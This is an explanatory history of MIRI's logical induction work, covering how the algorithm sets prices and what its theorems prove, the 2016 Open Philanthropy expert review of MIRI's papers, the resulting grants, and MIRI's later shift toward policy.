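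A trader can profit without knowing which of two sentences is true, even if neither is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but cannot settle either one. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each spends $5. Once the process outputs the theorem that at least one is true, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

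To count as exploiting the market, a trader must also keep its possible losses within a fixed limit. A trader might buy ten shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with a hundred and then a thousand. It gains each time, but its possible loss grows without limit, so it does not qualify.

The criterion weakens an older standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended ordinary probability theory by arguing that a rational person should never accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose. That standard is too strict for anyone with limited time, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the other person doesn't can construct such bets. A logical inductor may lose money to a better-informed trader for a long time, but it must not lose an unlimited amount to any efficient trader whose own risk is limited.

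### How the algorithm sets its prices

The right prices depend on what the traders will do, and the traders respond to the prices. Suitable prices still exist because each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must therefore do neither at some price in between. Without continuity, such a price might not exist. Given a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, traders could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above.

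The algorithm runs through these steps each day:

1. It lists the efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid order within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and the kth trader may start trading on day k.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
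3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm". The kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), which keeps the firm's total possible loss to $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, because the firm contains a fixed fraction of that trader's successful trades.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. Imagine taking a set of trial prices and raising each by the number of shares that the firm would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number that the firm would sell, but never going above $1 or below $0. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.
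5. The exact solution may involve irrational numbers. The algorithm therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The firm's total gains over all days stay below $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, and by step 3, no efficient trader does either. The proof works for any deductive process that a computer can run.

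### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their other theorems by describing a trader who would grow rich if the theorem were false. One theorem is that the price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up correctly. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 also had coherent limiting probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the main advantage of their algorithm to be how early it reaches good beliefs.

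If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however hard the theorems are to prove. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor eventually gives high probability to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The proof uses a trader that buys a theorem whenever its price is too low, waits for the process to prove it, and then buys another. The wait can be any length because the criterion sets no deadline for profit.

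The reasoner also learns relations between claims it can't yet decide. Suppose sentences come in a series of groups of seven, with exactly three true in each group. The reasoner's probabilities for the seven come to sum to 3 well before anyone can tell which three are true. This meets all the requirements *Inductive Coherence* had set out in April.

A similar theorem covers the statistical half of the problem. The Ackermann function grows so fast that its values quickly give positions in π that no computer can reach. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits at those positions, the inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that such a digit is a 7, even without a proof that the digits are random. The same approach gives 50% for the claims that come in growing blocks, using the April idea of checking forecasts on widely spaced claims.

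The calibration guarantee is weaker than it first sounds. Among claims that the inductor prices at about 80 cents, the share that turn out true approaches 80% if that share converges. If it keeps fluctuating, as it can with the growing blocks, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning close to 80%.

The remaining theorems are about self-reference. One concerns a sequence of sentences in which the nth is true exactly when its own probability on day n is below 50%. The probabilities converge to 50%, staying so close that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it. Christiano and his colleagues had obtained a probability of 50% for a similar sentence in 2013, but their proof only showed that suitable probabilities exist, while the 2016 algorithm computes them.

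A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later consider a sentence more than 95% likely, it will consider the sentence at least about 95% likely under that supposition, even if it doubts the sentence now. The exception is paradoxes, where it can tell in advance that its later belief will be mistaken. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that relies on proofs from having this kind of confidence in its future reasoning. However, the result covers only one reasoner's beliefs at different times, and an agent deciding whether to build a successor also has to judge the successor's goals and actions.

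If the axioms leave a sentence open, the inductor may assign it probability 0 or 1 on some days, but the probability always settles at a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one such sentence, though the inductor does come to assign a low probability to finding a contradiction in any particular computation it is asked about. Similarly, if a program never halts, the inductor's probability that it runs forever may never settle at 1, but the inductor comes to assign a low probability to the program stopping within any computable time.

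### The limits of the result

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Every day it must simulate a growing number of traders and search for prices by brute force, and its running time depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it lists the traders.

The guarantees also imply little about the prices on any given day. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profit. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) similarly notes that knowledge of every logical consequence holds in the limit but can fail at any finite time.

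A faster computer or a better design would not fully solve this. Suppose a general method could calculate, for any theorem and any level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. Anyone could then test a sentence by watching whether its price met the schedule. The price of an unprovable sentence approaches a limit below $1, so it would eventually miss the schedule for some level. The method would therefore separate theorems from non-theorems, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies no program can do. Particular kinds of sentence may still have useful schedules, but the paper does not provide any.

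The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that versions of ten more follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. The evidence is fairly good, since philosophers and statisticians had proposed many of these properties decades earlier for other reasons. But most of the formal versions concern the long run, so they may not help a person who needs good probabilities for a decision now.

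The algorithm fails three of the other five. It is inefficient, and it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a particular decision. It also doesn't become certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it, and no computable method can do so while also being coherent in the limit. The paper leaves two open, including how to reason about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. A similar difficulty arises in the 2014 agenda's decision theory, where a deterministic program has to consider actions it will not take.

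Soares compared the result to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which was also impractical but had led to methods that work well in practice. He contrasted Solomonoff's uncomputable method with the new computable one. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Solomonoff's method becomes computable if the programs it considers are limited, and logical induction would become uncomputable without the limit on its traders. The important difference is that Solomonoff's theory deals with uncertainty about observations, while logical induction deals with uncertainty about what follows from them.

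### Reception and later work

Yuan's post appeared on the *n-Category Café*, a blog run by research mathematicians, on 19 September 2016. Yuan was excited by the ideas and hoped they would explain mathematicians' informal probabilistic arguments about conjectures, such as the argument that there are no further Fermat primes. The post drew 25 comments. One commenter, Oscar Cunningham, correctly outlined the algorithm in three paragraphs, which suggests that people outside the institute could understand its central idea.

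David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, thought the paper offered very little on what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting questions in the field. He argued that mathematicians rely heavily on analogy, often before anyone has a theory that explains why two subjects are alike. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that an efficient program can express as two matching lists of statements. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take that form.

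Benson-Tilsen answered more generally that if mathematicians follow some efficient procedure for making good guesses, then some trader uses the same procedure, and the inductor's probabilities must eventually become at least as accurate as theirs. This is correct, but it doesn't address Corfield's question, because it doesn't explain the procedure. Yuan thought that how people use analogy was mainly a matter for cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

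The exchange is modest support for the institute's hope in 2013 that mathematical work would attract mathematicians. The mathematicians discussed the paper seriously and on its merits, with almost no mention of AI, but discussing a paper on a blog is much less than taking up the research. The institute also presented the work to specialists. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a series of reports in theoretical computer science, posted *Logical Induction* (2016) on 21 September, and Critch (2016) spoke about it at a logic seminar at the University of Pennsylvania in November. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by the same five authors, appeared in the proceedings of TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge.

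Researchers were still using logical induction in 2026. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) presents it to mathematicians as an addition to FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof in the time available or does not, whereas a logical inductor could give a probability that the other program will cooperate and revise it as more theorems arrive. Levine offers this as a precise model for an agent facing an unfamiliar program, but the accompanying open problem is about the length of FairBot's proofs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also cites the logical induction paper, along with several of the institute's 2015 and 2016 papers on idealised agents that reason about one another.

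Soares had suggested another use for logical inductors, which was to help machines learn what people want. If a person makes a losing move at chess, a machine should not conclude that the person wanted to lose, because they may not have seen the consequences. A logical inductor could serve as a model of someone who does not yet know everything that follows from their beliefs. He offered this as a possibility for future research and had no working method.

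Philosophers have continued to work on a related problem, which helps show what the 2016 paper achieved. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) look for a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic that a computer could calculate. They show that the language of arithmetic cannot even define a coherent assignment in the standard framework, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If they require certainty only for what is provable, arithmetic can define one, but a computer still can't calculate it.

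Logical induction is consistent with these results because it never produces the finished assignment. A computer can calculate the prices for any given day but not the limit they approach, since anyone who knew the limiting prices could tell theorems from non-theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up coherence on each day to get probabilities that a machine can compute and that become coherent over time.

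## What outside reviewers concluded in 2016, and what came after

Before deciding how much to give the institute in 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed its research in detail. The institute belonged to no academic field, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. The review is still the best outside evidence from the period, although it covered only part of the institute's output.

### The design of the review

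The institute sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped produce.

Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty: the two papers of April 2016, Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in the proof-checking logic HOL.

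Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight external reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. It could find only one suitable external reviewer for the HOL paper. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

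Logical induction, the result that the institute thought most impressive, received no external review. The institute had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and reviewed it.

The advisers also had their own views about which safety problems mattered. All four had co-written the more practical *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. Christiano, however, had worked with the institute and was the most optimistic of the four about its research.

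### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute had made limited progress on the Agent Foundations agenda. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, though some advisers thought that versions of the approach could be valuable if pursued well. It did not review the new machine learning agenda thoroughly, because very little work on it existed.

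Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After discussing it with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. The comparison covers only the reviewed results, and Soares had also proposed a paper on game theory that he expected to impress outsiders more than most of the others.

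The HOL paper was the clear exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, the paper was the first demonstration in a general-purpose proof system of programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a program that updates itself, and had apparently not built the proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

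*Inductive Coherence* fared worse. One external reviewer saw no reason why a real decision-maker's probabilities should have the properties the paper required. The algorithm's running time grew doubly exponentially, and someone who had to decide soon could not tell how far its current answer was from its final one. The reviewer had also looked briefly at two or three of the institute's other papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was nonetheless enthusiastic about the general area.

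*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) replies that the institute was starting from ideal methods that no computer can run, such as Solomonoff's, and working towards usable ones. It was not looking for practical algorithms, and from that starting point even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress, according to the reply. This is a fair defence of the method as theory, but it leaves open whether later steps would reach anything usable.

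### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to forecast them. The table gives his probabilities for the external reviewers' verdicts.

| Paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two reviewers, both critical |
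| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| HOL reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | One reviewer, strongly favourable |

He expected the advisers to rate the papers higher as progress on the institute's own agenda than as contributions to safety. He gave the HOL paper a 50% chance of being rated "good" on progress and a 15% chance on safety, and gave *Inductive Coherence* 45% and 20%.

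MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and said they mostly matched these low-confidence predictions. The predictions did match the reviews' overall tone. Soares also foresaw that reviewers would accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of ignoring standard simplifications from online learning, the study of forecasters that learn as results arrive. But reviewers received the HOL paper better than he expected, and he had written that he would be "quite surprised" if they found serious technical flaws.

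One external reviewer found problems in the proof of the main theorem of *Asymptotic Convergence*. The proof compares two forecasters on a selected sequence of claims, and it requires each comparison to be a fair bet given what is already known. Some quantities in the proof depended on the length of the sequence, which depended on later results, so they might reveal information about the future. The proof also used a random number in a bound that holds only for fixed numbers, and it assumed without argument that the quantities formed a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

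Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor posted clarifications confirming that the quantities depended only on earlier observations and did form a Markov chain, and the institute added her clarifications to the paper. Soares did not separately answer the objection about the random number, for which the reviewer had suggested a likely fix.

He had a better answer when the same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. In the paper's example of ever-larger blocks of identical results, a long run of true claims would lead this method to give the most weight to whichever forecaster always says "true", even though the next block might be entirely false.

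### What expert review could establish

The two external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* disagreed about how hard its results were to derive. One thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce them in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One reviewer listed earlier research that allowed unbounded delays, while the other knew of no one else who had considered them.

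Expert review worked best for checking the mathematics, because a reviewer can point to the line where a proof fails and the authors can fix it. It was less reliable for judging difficulty and novelty, where the verdict depended heavily on the reviewer. When a paper had only one external reviewer, as the HOL paper did, nobody could tell how much another expert would have disagreed. Relevance to safety was even harder to judge, because nobody had built the machines the research was about.

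Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had warned against looking for impressive mathematics. In comments that Soares later published, he wrote that methods for a safe AI would probably be simple at their core, and that a reviewer would think anyone could have found them. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that the institute was still confused. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open.

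The institute had also predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without a much longer conversation, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence against the work. But the same argument would apply equally to a failing programme, and it left donors with only the institute's own judgement to rely on. Soares hoped that a record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually make the work easier to judge.

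The shortage of qualified people also makes their judgments hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy suggested that Christiano was more optimistic because he had thought about these topics the longest and might understand them better. But people may also spend years on a subject because they already find it promising.

### Whether practical AI would reason this way

The advisers mainly doubted that the work was relevant. One adviser who reviewed the HOL paper expected future agents to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, in which case the Löbian obstacle would matter little. Even for an agent that did rely on proofs, the adviser saw easier solutions. Its makers could add enough axioms for any finite number of successors, or let it improve only certain parts of itself.

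The other adviser on that paper thought that an agent using probabilities could judge its own reliability much as people do, without running into the same difficulty. The adviser also doubted that anyone would understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them, but thought people could reasonably disagree, and rated the paper about as promising as other proposed safety research.

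An adviser reviewing *Inductive Coherence* objected that the paper was about reasoning well eventually, which is different from being safe. A system could meet the paper's conditions and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time. Missing some patterns, on the other hand, can be safe if the system measures its own uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning method's tendency to overestimate the value of its actions. Much of this objection also applies to logical induction.

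Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. The institute used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". But if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, he argued, the heuristic probably won't work well either, so designers would need to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. The institute had tried letting agents improve only parts of themselves, but found this did not help. Adding a finite number of axioms treated a symptom of a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning.

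Neither side expected people to understand well how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding. He thought it would be very hard, and doubted that people could make a system's abstract reasoning reliable without knowing the principles behind it. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI people built first.

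If Soares was right about the difficulty, the advisers' expectation that builders would not understand their systems was alarming. But someone can agree that understanding is essential and still doubt that the mathematics of idealised reasoners will provide it. Soares argued that heuristics inherit the faults of what they approximate. This argument is strongest for systems that people design to approximate an ideal, and the advisers did not expect people to build practical AI that way.

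The dispute continued after the review. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) called this approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let the institute hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had reservations about the research. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the figure that best reflected its attitude.

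Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving the institute any money had little to do with the papers. The institute had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and more funding could increase the number and variety of people working on safety. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate the institute's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Finally, Open Philanthropy thought it might be wrong about the research, in which case a grant could be very valuable, since traditional funders were unlikely to support the work.

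Open Philanthropy counted the institute's communication style against it, calling it "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic". It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem or afraid of being associated with the institute. It also reported instances of unprofessional behaviour by staff. Its intuition was that safety research would work best in close contact with machine learning, but apart from Taylor, the institute's researchers had very little practical experience in that field.

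### The larger grant of 2017

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million over three years, sooner and at a higher level than it had planned. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about the institute's technical work. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, so a large grant was less likely to look like a special endorsement.

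Taken together, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but there was now a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One enthusiastic expert does not outweigh a panel of doubtful ones on whether a project will probably succeed, but a funder backing many projects can reasonably support one that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted a similar argument from August 2017, that the institute's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

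### From alignment research to public policy

The institute began new research projects in the same year and kept most of the work private. Soares hoped to find practical foundations for AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive.

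This is evidence that the institute could not change which kind of AI came first, one of the two points on which Soares had thought he differed from the advisers. It does not directly test the 2014 agenda, because related work had continued alongside the new projects. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Kosoy and Alex Appel published a revised version of the optimal predictors paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. The institute expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, about four times its 2016 spending, and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

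By 2024 the institute's top priority was public communication and policy. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Some alignment research continued, but a member of its communications team, replying to a post by Roko, said there was "much less than before". In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute's governance researchers had six new papers accepted for a machine learning workshop in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

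The change of priority doesn't mean the institute now considers its earlier mathematics a mistake. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations work "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee said a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

### The deep learning condition, ten years later

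The advisers had agreed most strongly that the Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Ten of those years have passed, and this looks likely to happen. In a post marking the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents could automate hours-long programming tasks in 2025, and that by March 2026 an Anthropic model, Mythos, could hack at the level of a nation state. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025) that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

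Critics in the fundraiser discussion argued that the institute had never properly revised its case for the age of deep learning. One quoted Clara Collier's review of the book, in which she pointed out that current systems learn from human writing, and so from human values and ways of thinking. An employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, and that if alignment was hard for a machine its makers fully understood, it would be harder for one they had trained without understanding it. That reply supports Soares's view of how hard alignment is but does not address the advisers' doubt about whether the 2014 mathematics would help with such a machine.
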